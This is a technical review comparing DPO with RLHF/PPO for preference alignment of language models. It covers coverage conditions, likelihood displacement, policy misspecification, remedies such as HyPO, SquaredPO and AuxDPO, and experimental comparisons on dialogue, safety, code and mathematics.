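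Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, built a counterexample from this property. The reference policy gives responses y₁ and y₂ a probability of 0.5 each, and gives y₃ zero. The dataset contains one comparison, which y₁ won. If a and b are the trained policy's probabilities for y₁ and y₂, the DPO loss is

log( 1 + (b/a)^β )

This loss is lowest whenever b is zero and a is not. A policy that answers y₁ 10% of the time and y₃ 90% of the time therefore has the same loss as one that always answers y₁. RLHF cannot produce the first policy, because its formula multiplies y₃'s reference probability, which is zero, by a finite factor. Xu and colleagues conclude that every policy RLHF can produce from a dataset also minimises the DPO loss, but that RLHF cannot produce some of the policies that minimise it.

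The counterexample breaks two premises. Its only label is one-sided, and its reference policy gives y₃ zero probability. The theorem of Rafailov and colleagues assumes that the reference policy gives every response a nonzero probability, as a real language model does. If the reference policy gave y₃ even 1%, a reward model fitted to the same comparison could give y₃ any score, and RLHF could also end up with 90% on it.

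Xu and colleagues then trained small networks on a synthetic problem with eight prompts and eight responses, where the dataset covered only some of the pairs. DPO raised the probability of one response outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some unseen responses, but PPO still gave them low probabilities. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the KL penalty, which PPO computes on responses the policy generates during training, including ones absent from the preference data.

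Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, developed this idea into a theory without relying on one-sided labels. They distinguish two conditions on the reference policy:

- **Global coverage** means that no policy whatsoever gives a response more than C times its reference probability.
- **Local coverage** sets such a limit only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy.

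Without global coverage, a DPO policy can provably have an implicit reward that is accurate on average over responses from the reference policy and still score infinitely badly on the RLHF objective.

Suppose, for example, that the optimal policy gives y₁ and y₂ probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, β is 1, and the learned implicit reward of each is too low by 0.05. The learned policy then gives them probabilities of about 0.57 and 0.38, and the remaining 0.05 goes to y₃. The difference between the implicit rewards of y₁ and y₂ is still correct, so the DPO loss is the same as at the optimum. If the reference policy gives y₃ zero probability, the KL penalty is infinite.

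For RLHF, Song and colleagues assume that the reward model's scores stay between −R and R. The trained policy's KL divergence from the reference policy can then be at most 2R/β, so local coverage is enough to guarantee performance. The policy's shortfall from the best policy is at most proportional to the local coverage constant times the square root of the reward model's average squared error. The guarantee for DPO has the same form but uses the global coverage constant, which is never smaller than the local one.

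This separation depends on the bound R, because the counterexample would also defeat RLHF if the reward model could give y₃ an unlimited score. Song and colleagues acknowledge this, but they consider the bound realistic because developers routinely clip or normalise reward scores. DPO has no comparable limit on log(π/π_ref).

The coverage constants also limit what we can conclude from the theorem about real language models. If the reference policy gives each token of a 100-token response a probability of one half, the global constant is above 10³⁰, and the guarantee for DPO is useless. The local constant can be enormous too, because a policy can make a rare response many times more probable while keeping the KL divergence small. The theorem shows how RLHF can be safer with the same data, but it describes worst cases and doesn't establish how often DPO goes wrong.

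Song and colleagues tested the explanation by adding only the missing penalty to DPO. Their method, Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), applies the DPO loss to the fixed pairs and a KL penalty to fresh responses from the policy. Nobody labels the fresh responses, and there is no reward model. On Reddit summaries, a 2.8-billion-parameter model had these results:

| Method | Win rate, judged by GPT-4 | KL divergence from the reference policy |
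|---|---|---|
| DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

Reduced control over the policy's distance from the reference therefore accounts for part of what DPO loses by training offline, and developers can regain that control without new preference labels. It does not account for the whole loss, since Song and colleagues note that PPO still had a higher win rate than HyPO on this task. On MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions, HyPO scored 8.09 and DPO 7.75, but Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 8.10 before this training, so HyPO prevented damage but did not improve the model.

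Pipano and colleagues (2026) define an objective whose penalty term covers only responses in the preference dataset, and prove that it leads to the same DPO loss as the full RLHF objective. Minimising the loss therefore does not guarantee that the policy stays close to the reference policy on responses outside that dataset.

They also calculate that the partial penalty can favor lowering the probability of every response in the data. Each response contributes π_ref · t log t, where t is its new probability divided by its reference probability. This term is lowest at t = 1/e, or about 0.37. In the full KL divergence, the contributions of other responses offset such negative values, but the partial penalty leaves most of those responses out. If some response outside the data has a reward at least as high as those inside it, every optimum of the partial objective cuts the probability of all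 responses in the data, including the preferred ones, to about 37% of their reference values or less.

### Likelihood displacement

Researchers had already seen in training that DPO often lowers the probability of the preferred response along with that of the rejected one. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The loss still falls because the rejected response loses probability faster.

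A fall in the preferred response's probability is not always an error. In the earlier example, where A, B and C have rewards of 1, 2 and 0, people prefer A to C, but the optimum that DPO and RLHF share lowers A's probability from 0.5 to 0.36 because B is better than both. Displacement is harmful when it shifts probability to worse responses.

An example set up by Song and colleagues shows how a network determines which responses gain probability. Three responses have the features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and the model scores each response with a learned weighted sum of its features. All three start with a probability of one third. A rater compares only the first two responses and prefers the second. Training moves the weights along the difference between their features, (−½, ½), which lowers the score of the first response, leaves that of the second unchanged and raises that of the third.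 Once neighbouring scores are 1 point apart, the probabilities are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, so the preferred response has lost probability to a response that no rater saw.

If the third response is the best, the model has generalised correctly, and Song and colleagues regard falling probabilities as desirable in such cases. The same update is harmful if the third response is the worst. A reward model with the same features would extrapolate in the same direction, so this kind of displacement alone does not distinguish DPO from RLHF.

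### How displacement can reverse a model's behaviour

Razin and colleagues found harmful displacement even when they trained models with DPO on a single prompt, with one token as the preferred response and another as the rejected one. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" lowered the probability of "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39, while "No" and "Never" became more likely.

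The explanation involves the vectors a language model uses to represent its output tokens. A DPO update raises a token's probability according to how well its vector aligns with the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. "No" and "Never" have similar meanings, and the subtraction removes what they share. The remaining direction can have little to do with refusal, and may even point towards "Yes".

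For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score, which compares the network's internal representations of the two responses, summed over all their tokens. To test it, they trained models on sets of 512 pairs with different scores. Sets with higher scores produced larger falls in the preferred responses' probability, while sets with the lowest scores raised it. The number of differences between the two texts did not predict displacement.

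They then examined safety training. For each unsafe prompt in the SORRY-Bench benchmark, the model generated two responses, and a judge model labelled each as a refusal or not. Refusals counted as preferred, and a reward model broke ties. The models already refused most of the prompts, so both responses were refusals in over 70% of pairs. DPO then cut the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts.

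Both responses in each pair came from the model being trained, so a mismatch between the data and the reference policy cannot explain the result. The models were trained only to refuse, so a trade-off with helpfulness cannot explain it either. But this dataset was an especially bad case, because most pairs contrasted two acceptable answers. Razin and colleagues note that DPO usually improves general instruction following, which suggests that displacement is often harmless there.

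*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) supports part of the explanation. A single training step on one pair raised the probability of paraphrases of the preferred response but had almost no effect on unrelated text. The paper suggests that this spillover between similar responses may cause displacement. The experiment did not show displacement, however, because the preferred response itself also became more probable.

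### Remedies for displacement

Razin and colleagues got the best results by removing the problematic pairs. When they kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, DPO raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but keeping more made the rates fall again. Adding a supervised term to the loss, which directly raises the probability of preferred responses, also prevented the fall but raised refusal rates less than filtering did. Single-token training with IPO produced similar displacement, so switching to IPO does not solve the problem.

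Pipano and colleagues change the penalty instead. Their method, SquaredPO, replaces t log t with (log t)²/2, which is lowest when a response keeps its reference probability. In the resulting loss, the effective β for a response increases as its probability falls. The summarisation model trained with SquaredPO won 50.8%, 50.6% and 51.0% of comparisons with the starting model after one, two and four passes through the data. It avoided DPO's decline but barely improved on the starting model, though they had not tuned its settings. Preferred responses still lost probability, but less than under DPO. The theory shows that a penalty with this kind of minimum is necessary to prevent displacement, but not that it is sufficient.

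Filtering discards most of the data, and pairs of similar responses may still hold useful information. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, try to use these pairs without applying the DPO loss to them. Their method, ComPO, makes small random changes to the model, checks whether each one makes the preferred response more probable and the rejected one less probable, and combines the results into an update direction. They report better results than existing direct methods on models from the Mistral, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, and changes in probability consistent with less displacement.

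These checks use only the two responses in a pair, so an online version of ComPO also measures the policy's KL divergence on new, unlabelled responses, as HyPO does. Chen and colleagues prove a performance guarantee for a basic form of it, assuming local coverage. They caution that limiting the divergence does not ensure this coverage, which is a separate assumption about the reference policy.

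## When the model cannot represent the best policy

The formula for the optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by its own factor. A policy can follow this formula only if training can change the probability of each response independently of the others. *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator* calls such a model "tabular", because it is like a table with a separate entry for every prompt and response. Real language models are not tabular. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ responses of 100 tokens, and a network with a few billion parameters has to assign probabilities to all of them, so any change to its parameters shifts many probabilities at once.

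A reward or a policy is realizable if some setting of the network's parameters produces it. Without realizability, DPO and RLHF can produce different policies even when the labels are unlimited, follow the Bradley-Terry model and cover every response.

### DPO as a projection

Every policy the network can represent has an implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref). If the true reward is among these implicit rewards, up to a constant for each prompt, DPO finds it. If it isn't, DPO has to settle for the nearest one. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, work out what "nearest" means here. They prove that DPO selects the implicit reward that minimises

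Σ n(y₁, y₂) · KL( p*(y₁, y₂) ‖ p̂(y₁, y₂) )

The sum runs over all pairs of responses. The weight n is the number of times the pair appears in the dataset, p* is the rate at which people prefer y₁ to y₂, and p̂ is the rate that the implicit reward predicts. Geometrically, DPO projects the true reward onto the set of rewards that the policy can express.

The weights don't matter if the true reward lies in that set, because every term can then be zero. Otherwise DPO fits the frequently compared pairs more closely, which makes its fit to the rest worse. Fitting a straight line to a curve has the same problem, because the slope depends on where the measurements lie, and taking more measurements in the same places doesn't help.

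In RLHF, a sufficiently flexible reward model learns the true reward from the comparisons, regardless of how often the dataset compares each pair. The policy stage then searches for the policy that scores highest on the RLHF objective among those the network can represent, and the comparison frequencies no longer affect the result.

### A policy with one parameter

Gopalan and colleagues illustrate the difference with one prompt and three responses, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. The reference policy has θ = 0, so each response starts at one third. Raising θ moves probability from B to A, and lowering it does the reverse. In the unrestricted optimum, A and B are both more likely than C, which no value of θ can achieve.

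Up to a shared constant, the implicit rewards of A, B and C are βθ, −βθ and 0. Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between A and C. People prefer A in 73% of them, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1, so DPO sets βθ to 1. With β = 10, θ is 0.1. This also sets B's implicit reward to −1, so B, the best response, loses probability even though no one judged it bad.

| Policy, with β = 10 | θ | A (reward 2) | B (reward 3) | C (reward 1) | Average reward |
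|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 2.00 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons A with C | 0.10 | 0.367 | 0.301 | 0.332 | 1.97 |
| DPO, all pairs equally common | −0.04 | 0.319 | 0.348 | 0.333 | 2.01 |
| RLHF with the true reward | −0.05 | 0.316 | 0.351 | 0.333 | 2.02 |
| Unrestricted policy, either method | – | 0.332 | 0.367 | 0.301 | 2.07 |

DPO moves in the wrong direction once comparisons of A with C outnumber each of the other two kinds by more than about 3.6 to 1. RLHF with the true reward can never lower the average reward, because the reference policy is always available and has no penalty. A policy with a lower average reward and a positive penalty therefore cannot be the optimum.

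The problems with limited data do not explain this failure. The labels are unlimited, the minimisation is exact, and the uniform reference policy satisfies the global coverage condition of Song and colleagues with C = 3. The result is also worse than ordinary likelihood displacement, because B loses probability and A gains it, even though B beats A 73% of the time.

RLHF does better than DPO in this example because its reward model is more flexible than its policy. The example assumes that the reward model can represent the rewards 2, 3 and 1. If it could only give scores of the form s, −s and 0, it would learn s = 1 from the same comparisons, and RLHF would produce the same policy as DPO.

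### AuxDPO

In the example, RLHF does better because its solution doesn't depend on the part of the reward that the policy cannot act on. Near the reference policy, changing θ moves probability between A and B and hardly affects C, so only the reward gap between A and B matters. Adding the same amount to both rewards would leave the RLHF solution unchanged. DPO cannot separate out such an amount, so it can only account for people's preference for A over C by raising θ.

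Gopalan and colleagues therefore propose AuxDPO, which adds an auxiliary correction δ to the implicit reward of each response in the DPO loss. For a single prompt, the corrections have to satisfy

Σ π_ref(y) · δ(y) · ∇ log π_ref(y) = 0

This condition means that adding δ to the reward does not affect which small parameter changes raise the average reward. Without this condition, the corrections could fit all the preferences and the policy would learn nothing.

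In the example, the condition requires A and B to have the same correction. The true reward then splits exactly into two parts:

(2, 3, 1) = (−0.5, 0.5, 0) + (2.5, 2.5, 1)

The left-hand part is the implicit reward of a policy with βθ = −0.5, and the right-hand part is the correction. With β = 10 this gives θ = −0.05, nearly the RLHF solution. The split fits every pair perfectly, so the result no longer depends on how often each pair appears in the dataset.

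Gopalan and colleagues prove that AuxDPO approaches the RLHF solution as β grows, but at a small β it can stop well short. They simulated 50 comparisons of A with C and 5 of each of the other pairs, with parameter values that match β = 1. DPO lowered the average reward from 2 to 1.90, while AuxDPO raised it to 2.20 with θ = −0.5. The exact RLHF optimum at β = 1 is near θ = −1, with an average reward of 2.42, so AuxDPO achieved only about half of the optimum's gain in reward.

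They then trained three language models with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters and tested them on the benchmarks MMLU-Pro and RewardBench v2. The training data came either from the same benchmark as the test data or from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. One measure was accuracy, or how often the model gave the better response in a pair a higher probability. AuxDPO improved on DPO in all twelve combinations of model, benchmark and training data. With the smallest model, trained on UltraFeedback and tested on RewardBench v2, DPO lowered accuracy by 8% relative to the starting model and AuxDPO raised it by 18%.

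The gains also appeared in written answers. Llama-3.1-8B answered 25.4% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly before preference training, 27.1% after DPO on UltraFeedback and 39.3% after AuxDPO. DPO made the model worse at several subjects, including biology, history and law.

These are large improvements, but it's unclear whether they come from the mechanism in the theory. AuxDPO learns two corrections for each training pair. An 8-billion-parameter model has far more parameters than UltraFeedback has responses, so the gradients of different responses are generally linearly independent. In that case, only zero corrections satisfy the condition exactly, which reduces AuxDPO to DPO. For large models, Gopalan and colleagues enforce the condition only approximately, one batch at a time, and add a term that keeps the corrections from vanishing. The experiments also don't include a model trained with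 RLHF, so they don't show whether AuxDPO brings a language model closer to the RLHF solution.

### Four combinations of reward model and policy

The reward model can also be the weaker network. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares DPO and RLHF when the reward model can or cannot represent the true reward, and when the policy can or cannot represent the optimal policy. It assumes unlimited data and exact optimisation, and measures both methods by the RLHF objective under the true reward.

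One of their constructions can illustrate all four combinations. Responses A and B have a reward of 12 and C has a reward of 0, with β = 1 and a uniform reference policy. A restricted network always scores C halfway between A and B. For a policy, the score is its implicit reward. These are the resulting values of the objective:

| Reward model | Policy | RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | Unrestricted | 11.6 | 11.6 |
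| Unrestricted | Restricted | 10.9 | 8.0 |
| Restricted | Unrestricted | 8.0 | 11.6 |
| Restricted | Restricted in the same way | 8.0 | 8.0 |

**Both networks adequate.** The original proof applies, and DPO and RLHF reach the same optimum.

**Only the policy is too weak.** RLHF does at least as well as DPO, and sometimes better. In one example, the labels show a tie between A and B, with both beating C. If the policy scores A above C, it must score B below C, so fitting one label better means fitting the other worse, and DPO stays at the reference policy. RLHF has learned the true reward and can give nearly all the probability to A, or to B. This reduces variety but avoids C, and the gain in reward is larger than the increase in the KL penalty.

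**Only the reward model is too weak.** This case favours DPO. The comparisons pull the reward model in the same opposing directions, so it gives all three responses the same score and RLHF stays at the reference policy. DPO finds the optimal policy directly from the comparisons. RLHF can lose information when it compresses the comparisons into a reward model, and the policy stage cannot recover it.

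When the reward model and the policy are both too weak, neither DPO nor RLHF finds the true optimum, but they again give the same result if the two networks can express exactly the same rewards. If one network can express more than the other, either method can win, and the winner is not always the method with the more expressive network. Shi and colleagues construct exceptions in both directions. In one, the policy is more expressive, but RLHF wins by 0.73 to 0.67 because the only reward its reward model can represent happens to be useful. In another, the reward model is more expressive, but it leads RLHF to a worse policy than DPO, by only about 0.000005.

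In each case, the method returns the best available policy for the reward it has learned, explicitly or implicitly. Comparing DPO with RLHF therefore means comparing the quality of the rewards they learn.

### What fresh responses can and cannot repair

Online DPO changes the weights in the projection because the policy's own responses determine which pairs the labellers compare. Shi and colleagues found numerically that changing the weights doesn't help in the example where A and B tie. Even when they limited how far apart the scores of A and B could be, both offline and online DPO returned to the reference policy.

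When the rewards are changed to 24, 12 and 0, with the same restrictions on the reward model and the policy, offline DPO and RLHF both reach a value of about 15.6, and online DPO reaches 20.3. Comparisons of B with C lower offline DPO's value, because raising B above C means lowering A. As online DPO makes A more probable, the policy produces fewer pairs of B and C, so those comparisons affect training less. Sampling new responses can therefore correct an unhelpful choice of pairs, but it doesn't let the policy represent a reward it couldn't represent before.

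### Why a policy has more to represent than a reward model

Shi and colleagues argue that in practice the policy is more likely than a reward model of the same size to be too weak. A reward model scores a finished response, but a policy's probability for an early token has to reflect everything that might follow.

The formula for the optimal policy can be rewritten for a single token:

π*(token | text so far) ∝ π_ref(token | text so far) · exp( q*(token | text so far) / β )

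Here q* is a form of Q-value, the expected future reward after a given action. For the last token of a response, q* equals the reward of the whole response. For an earlier token, it is

β log E[ exp( q*(next token) / β ) ]

where the average is over the reference policy's choices for the next token. Calculating q* therefore starts at the end of every possible response and works backwards.

Suppose a response has two tokens, and the reward is 2 if the second token is "good" and 0 otherwise, with β = 1. The reference policy opens with X or Y equally often. It continues with "good" 90% of the time after X and 20% of the time after Y. The reward model only has to check the last token, but the policy's first-token probabilities have to reflect q*, which is log(0.9·e² + 0.1) = 1.91 for X and log(0.2·e² + 0.8) = 0.82 for Y. The best policy therefore opens with X 75% of the time. The reward doesn't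 depend on the first token, so q* differs only because the reference policy is more likely to continue with "good" after X.

A DPO policy has to learn a mixture of the reward and the reference policy's behaviour, while a reward model only has to learn the reward. Shi and colleagues suggest that this is why a reward model much smaller than the policy often gives acceptable results. For example, Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to train a 175-billion-parameter policy. Shi and colleagues' argument is similar to a hypothesis by Swamy and colleagues that judging a response can be simpler than producing one.

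The argument is plausible but does not prove that the policy always has the harder task. If the reference policy continued the same way after X as after Y, q* would be equal for both, and the policy's first token would need no adjustment.

### When the true reward is simple

The extra complexity of q* can also make DPO need more labels than RLHF, even if the reward model and the policy can both represent what they have to learn. Shi and colleagues prove this for a task with two-token responses. Each first token has d features, but the reward is sparse: only k of them, with k much smaller than d, affect the token's own contribution to the reward. They choose the reference policy and the second token's features so that the value of what follows depends on many features of the first token. The reward model therefore has to learn k nonzero weights, while the policy has to learn up to d.

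Given n labelled pairs, the reward model's error is at most of the order of √(k log d / n), while DPO's is at least of the order of d/n. Both errors are the squared difference between the true and learned reward gaps, averaged over the training pairs. For DPO, the learned reward is the implicit reward.

The bounds shrink at different speeds, however, so they establish an advantage for reward learning only when n is well below d²/(k log d). The proof also requires n to be at least of the order of d. With d = 1,000 and k = 10, and ignoring constant factors, the bounds are:

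| Labelled pairs | Reward model, error at most | DPO, error at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.26 | 1.00 |
| 5,000 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| 14,500 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 100,000 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The theorem thus shows a gap between DPO and RLHF from about 1,000 to 14,500 pairs. The last row compares an upper bound on one method's error with a lower bound on the other's, so it does not mean that DPO is better with more data. Reward learning by ordinary maximum likelihood also has an error of at most order d/n, so it can match DPO's rate.

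For the quality of the final policy, the bounds separate the two methods over a narrower range of dataset sizes. RLHF's shortfall from the best policy is at most on the order of (k log d / n)^(1/4), and DPO's is at least on the order of d/n. With the same values of d and k, and ignoring factors that depend on the features, these bounds give a gap only up to about 2,400 pairs.

The advantage also depends on how developers fit the reward model. The theorem uses an ℓ₁ penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the weights and drives most of them to zero. The usual reward-model loss has no such penalty. Shi and colleagues also note that if a policy assigned each whole response a single score, instead of multiplying token probabilities, the policy and the reward model would have the same optimal weights and need the same number of labels.

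### Evidence from trained models

Shi and colleagues tested their predictions with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) on prompts from the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. They used an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. They compared RLHF with online DPO and repeated each run three times.

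RLHF did better when only the policy was weak, and DPO did better when only the reward model was weak. DPO also did better when both were weak, which Shi and colleagues attribute to their reward model being the more limited of the two. When both were adequate, RLHF's lead over online DPO after the same amount of training grew as the researchers increased the scale of the rewards from 0.4 to 4, even though the two methods share an optimum. Their analysis suggests this is because online DPO follows nearly the same path as RLHF only if the policy already fits the reward gaps closely, and large gaps make the approximation worse.

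In a separate experiment, they trained reward models and DPO policies on 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs. The reward models predicted preferences better than the DPO policies' implicit rewards did, particularly with fewer pairs. The difference is in the direction the theorem predicts, but the experiment did not vary the sparsity of the reward, so it can't show that sparsity caused the difference.

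Shi and colleagues also cite the film-review experiment of Rafailov and colleagues as a case where DPO beat PPO because the reward model was weak. A weak reward model cannot be the whole explanation, because DPO also beat PPO when PPO was given the true reward.

### How close large models come to realizability

Neither Gopalan and colleagues nor Shi and colleagues measure how far a large model is from being able to represent the optimal policy. Counting parameters shows only that a network cannot represent every conceivable reward, and people's preferences are much more regular than an arbitrary reward. People tend to rate two wordings of the same answer similarly, and a language model also treats such wordings similarly, so the best policy it can represent may be close to the true optimum.

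Gopalan and colleagues provide some indirect evidence by training different fractions of their models' layers. Accuracy generally rose as they trained more of the network, with little gain beyond 75%. AuxDPO had a clear advantage over DPO when they trained only the last block, or only a small low-rank adapter inside it. Such adapters are a common way to save memory, and they restrict the policy far more than full fine-tuning.

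Unlike the one-parameter policy, a fully trained large model can generally match almost any set of implicit rewards on the responses in its training data, because it has billions of parameters and only a few hundred thousand pairs to fit. The projection theorem covers the case of unlimited comparisons, where the policy has to fit all possible responses at once. In an ordinary training run, the number of labels is likely to be a tighter limit than the network's capacity, and the more pressing problem is how the model generalizes to responses that nobody compared.

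## Experiments comparing DPO with reinforcement learning

Two large comparisons from 2024 tested PPO against the published form of DPO, so they cannot separate the effects of the reward model, the fresh responses and the reinforcement-learning algorithm. Other experiments kept the loss or the reward model fixed and varied the source of the responses.

### Dialogue, safety and code

Xu and colleagues asked why products such as ChatGPT relied on PPO when DPO often had the best results on academic benchmarks. They suspected that PPO had been set up poorly, so they made three changes to a standard implementation. They rescaled the advantages (the amounts by which outcomes exceeded the critic's estimates) within each batch, enlarged the batches from 64 responses to 512, and slowly updated the reference policy toward the policy being trained.

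The changes mattered most for code. After supervised fine-tuning, CodeLlama-34B solved 38.6% of the introductory problems in APPS, a set of programming exercises, within five attempts. Standard PPO reduced this to 18.0%. Adding the three changes one after another raised it to 38.1%, 42.3% and 44.4%. The third change also departs from the equivalence proof's assumption of a fixed reference policy.

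For dialogue, Xu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on 170,000 human comparisons of assistant answers. A reward model that was not used in training gave the answers an average score of 0.532 before preference training, 0.611 after DPO and 0.718 after PPO. GPT-4 also compared the two models' answers to 100 prompts, preferring PPO's answer 42 times and DPO's 30 times, with 28 ties. If the models were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in five. Human judges favoured PPO by a similar margin, 45 to 29, though they agreed with GPT-4 on only 60% of the comparisons.

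*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), an overview, still cites the 42-to-30 result as part of its argument that reinforcement learning appears to be a necessary step. That result comes from a hundred prompts and a small model from 2023, which is weak support for such a general conclusion.

The safety results depend on the choice of data. In the main comparison on the SafeRLHF dataset, 99.5% of the PPO model's answers were safe, against 95.8% for DPO. PPO scored 1.69 for helpfulness and DPO −2.86, on a scale where zero matches a model released by the dataset's creators. But the DPO model learned only from pairs with one safe and one unsafe response, while PPO's reward model learned from all the pairs. In an appendix, which reports PPO results with the same filter, PPO's helpfulness fell to −8.04 and its safety rate to 94.9%, both worse than DPO's.

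Xu and colleagues explain that the reward model learned only about safety from the filtered data, so the PPO model often refused to answer. When they removed only the pairs in which both responses were unsafe, PPO again outperformed DPO, scoring 5.88 to 2.46 on helpfulness and 92.6% to 80.8% on safety.

The largest gap appeared on CodeContest, a set of harder competition problems. The fine-tuned model solved 15.2% of them, the PPO model 22.4% and the DPO model none. For each problem, Xu and colleagues sampled 1,000 programs, ran them on public tests and submitted ten. The DPO model learned from correct and incorrect programs in the dataset, while the PPO model learned from test results on its own programs. After one pass through the data, the DPO model often wrote meaningless fragments of code. Its score of zero therefore reflects a training collapse and is weak evidence about the optimum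 of the DPO loss.

A smaller experiment on APPS suggests that a mismatch between the data and the reference policy contributed to such failures. A 13-billion-parameter model trained with DPO solved 0.24% of problems without prior supervised fine-tuning on code solutions and 12.8% with it. PPO was much less sensitive to the starting model, solving 13.8% without the fine-tuning and 15.1% with it.

### The same labels and starting model

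Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) made a more even comparison in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They started every run from Tülu 2 13B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, and used five preference datasets with at most 60,908 pairs each. DPO trained on the pairs directly. For PPO, they fitted a reward model to the same pairs and had the policy answer the same prompts. Both methods therefore had the same human information, but the comparison didn't separate the effects of the remaining differences between PPO and DPO.

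PPO's average score across 11 benchmarks was higher than DPO's on all five datasets, by 0.7 points overall. The table shows PPO's score minus DPO's, in points.

| Preference data | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 0.0 | +4.0 | −2.0 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | −1.0 | +0.5 | −2.7 | +12.1 | +1.2 |
| HH-RLHF | +1.0 | +1.7 | −2.0 | −0.6 | +0.1 |
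| Nectar | +5.4 | +6.6 | −8.0 | −0.7 | +0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | +1.1 | +1.8 | +2.2 | −0.1 | +1.2 |

Among these categories, only coding improved on every dataset. Ivison and colleagues report an average safety gain of 2.3 points, but nearly all of it comes from Chatbot Arena, where volunteers seem to prefer more toxic answers and DPO fit that preference more closely than PPO did. On four of the five datasets, PPO made the model less truthful than DPO did. The PPO models also wrote out their reasoning steps far more often, which may explain some of the gains in reasoning.

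The choice of data mattered much more than the choice of algorithm. When Ivison and colleagues trained DPO models on 14 datasets, their average scores ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. Increasing the reward model from 13 billion to 70 billion parameters raised PPO's best average only from 62.2 to 62.8, but raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 53% to 58%.

PPO can also train on prompts that have no labelled responses, which DPO as published cannot do. With GSM8K's own training questions as prompts and a large reward model, PPO reached 62% accuracy, compared with 46% before preference training.

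### Fresh responses with the same loss

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared online and offline training with the same IPO loss, so neither version involved PPO or a value network. The study used an 11-billion-parameter preference model in place of human judgement, both to relabel the pairs in four public datasets and to evaluate the trained policies, most of which had 770 million parameters.

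Offline training used the relabelled pairs directly, with labels from the judge itself. For online training, the researchers fitted a smaller preference model to those pairs and used it to label fresh responses from the policy, so the online labels were less accurate. Even so, online training reached a higher peak win rate on all four datasets and generally did better at the same KL divergence from the starting policy. With both methods, performance eventually declined as the policy moved further from its starting point.

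To find the cause, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs and trained offline on them. The offline run then had the same responses and labels as the online run, but this helped little on three of the four datasets. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, so the pairs didn't have to come from the latest policy.

The equivalence proof assumes that the loss is minimised exactly, and the order of the data does not change the minimum of a fixed loss. The drop in performance from shuffling must therefore come from training a real network with a limited number of updates, where the order of the data can affect the result.

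Better responses alone didn't solve the problem either. The researchers had the finished online policy write both responses in each pair and the 11-billion-parameter model label them. Offline training on these pairs produced a policy only slightly better than the starting model and far worse than the policy that had written the responses. Offline training worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the starting policy. Comparisons seem to help most when they are between responses that the policy being trained is likely to write.

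The gap also persisted when Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with supervised training on the preferred responses, except on Chatbot Arena data. It narrowed only slowly as policy size increased to 11 billion parameters.

*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar et al., 2024) helps explain why researchers had reached different conclusions about online training. It separates on-policy sampling from the "negative gradient", the part of an update that lowers the probability of bad responses. DPO has a negative gradient, but supervised training on preferred responses does not. The paper calls methods with either feature "mode-seeking", meaning they concentrate probability on some good responses instead of spreading it across all of them.

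According to Ivison and colleagues, Tajwar and colleagues found that both ingredients matter when the preference data are skewed and the best responses are far from those the starting model usually writes. Tang and colleagues report that the same study found no clear advantage to online training when the highest-reward responses are among those already in the offline data. An offline dataset can therefore be enough for a small change in behaviour that stays close to the data.

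### How much of the gap online DPO closes

If fresh responses account for most of PPO's advantage, DPO should perform about as well when it also trains on them. Xu and colleagues tested an iterative form of DPO, in which the model generates new responses, a reward model or code tests label them, and training resumes from the latest policy. Lanchantin and colleagues refreshed the responses more often and compared DPO with GRPO. In their mathematics experiments, an automatic answer checker labeled the responses.

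The table's last column gives the fraction of the gap between offline DPO and reinforcement learning that DPO closed when it was trained on fresh responses.

| Task | Offline DPO | DPO with fresh responses | Reinforcement learning | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, reward score (Xu and colleagues) | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 | 63% |
| CodeContest, % solved (Xu and colleagues) | 0.0 | 3.2 | 22.4 | 14% |
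| Arena-Hard, score (Lanchantin and colleagues) | 38.2 | 50.4 | 54.3 | 76% |
| Math500, % correct (Lanchantin and colleagues) | 53.7 | 58.7 | 58.1 | all |
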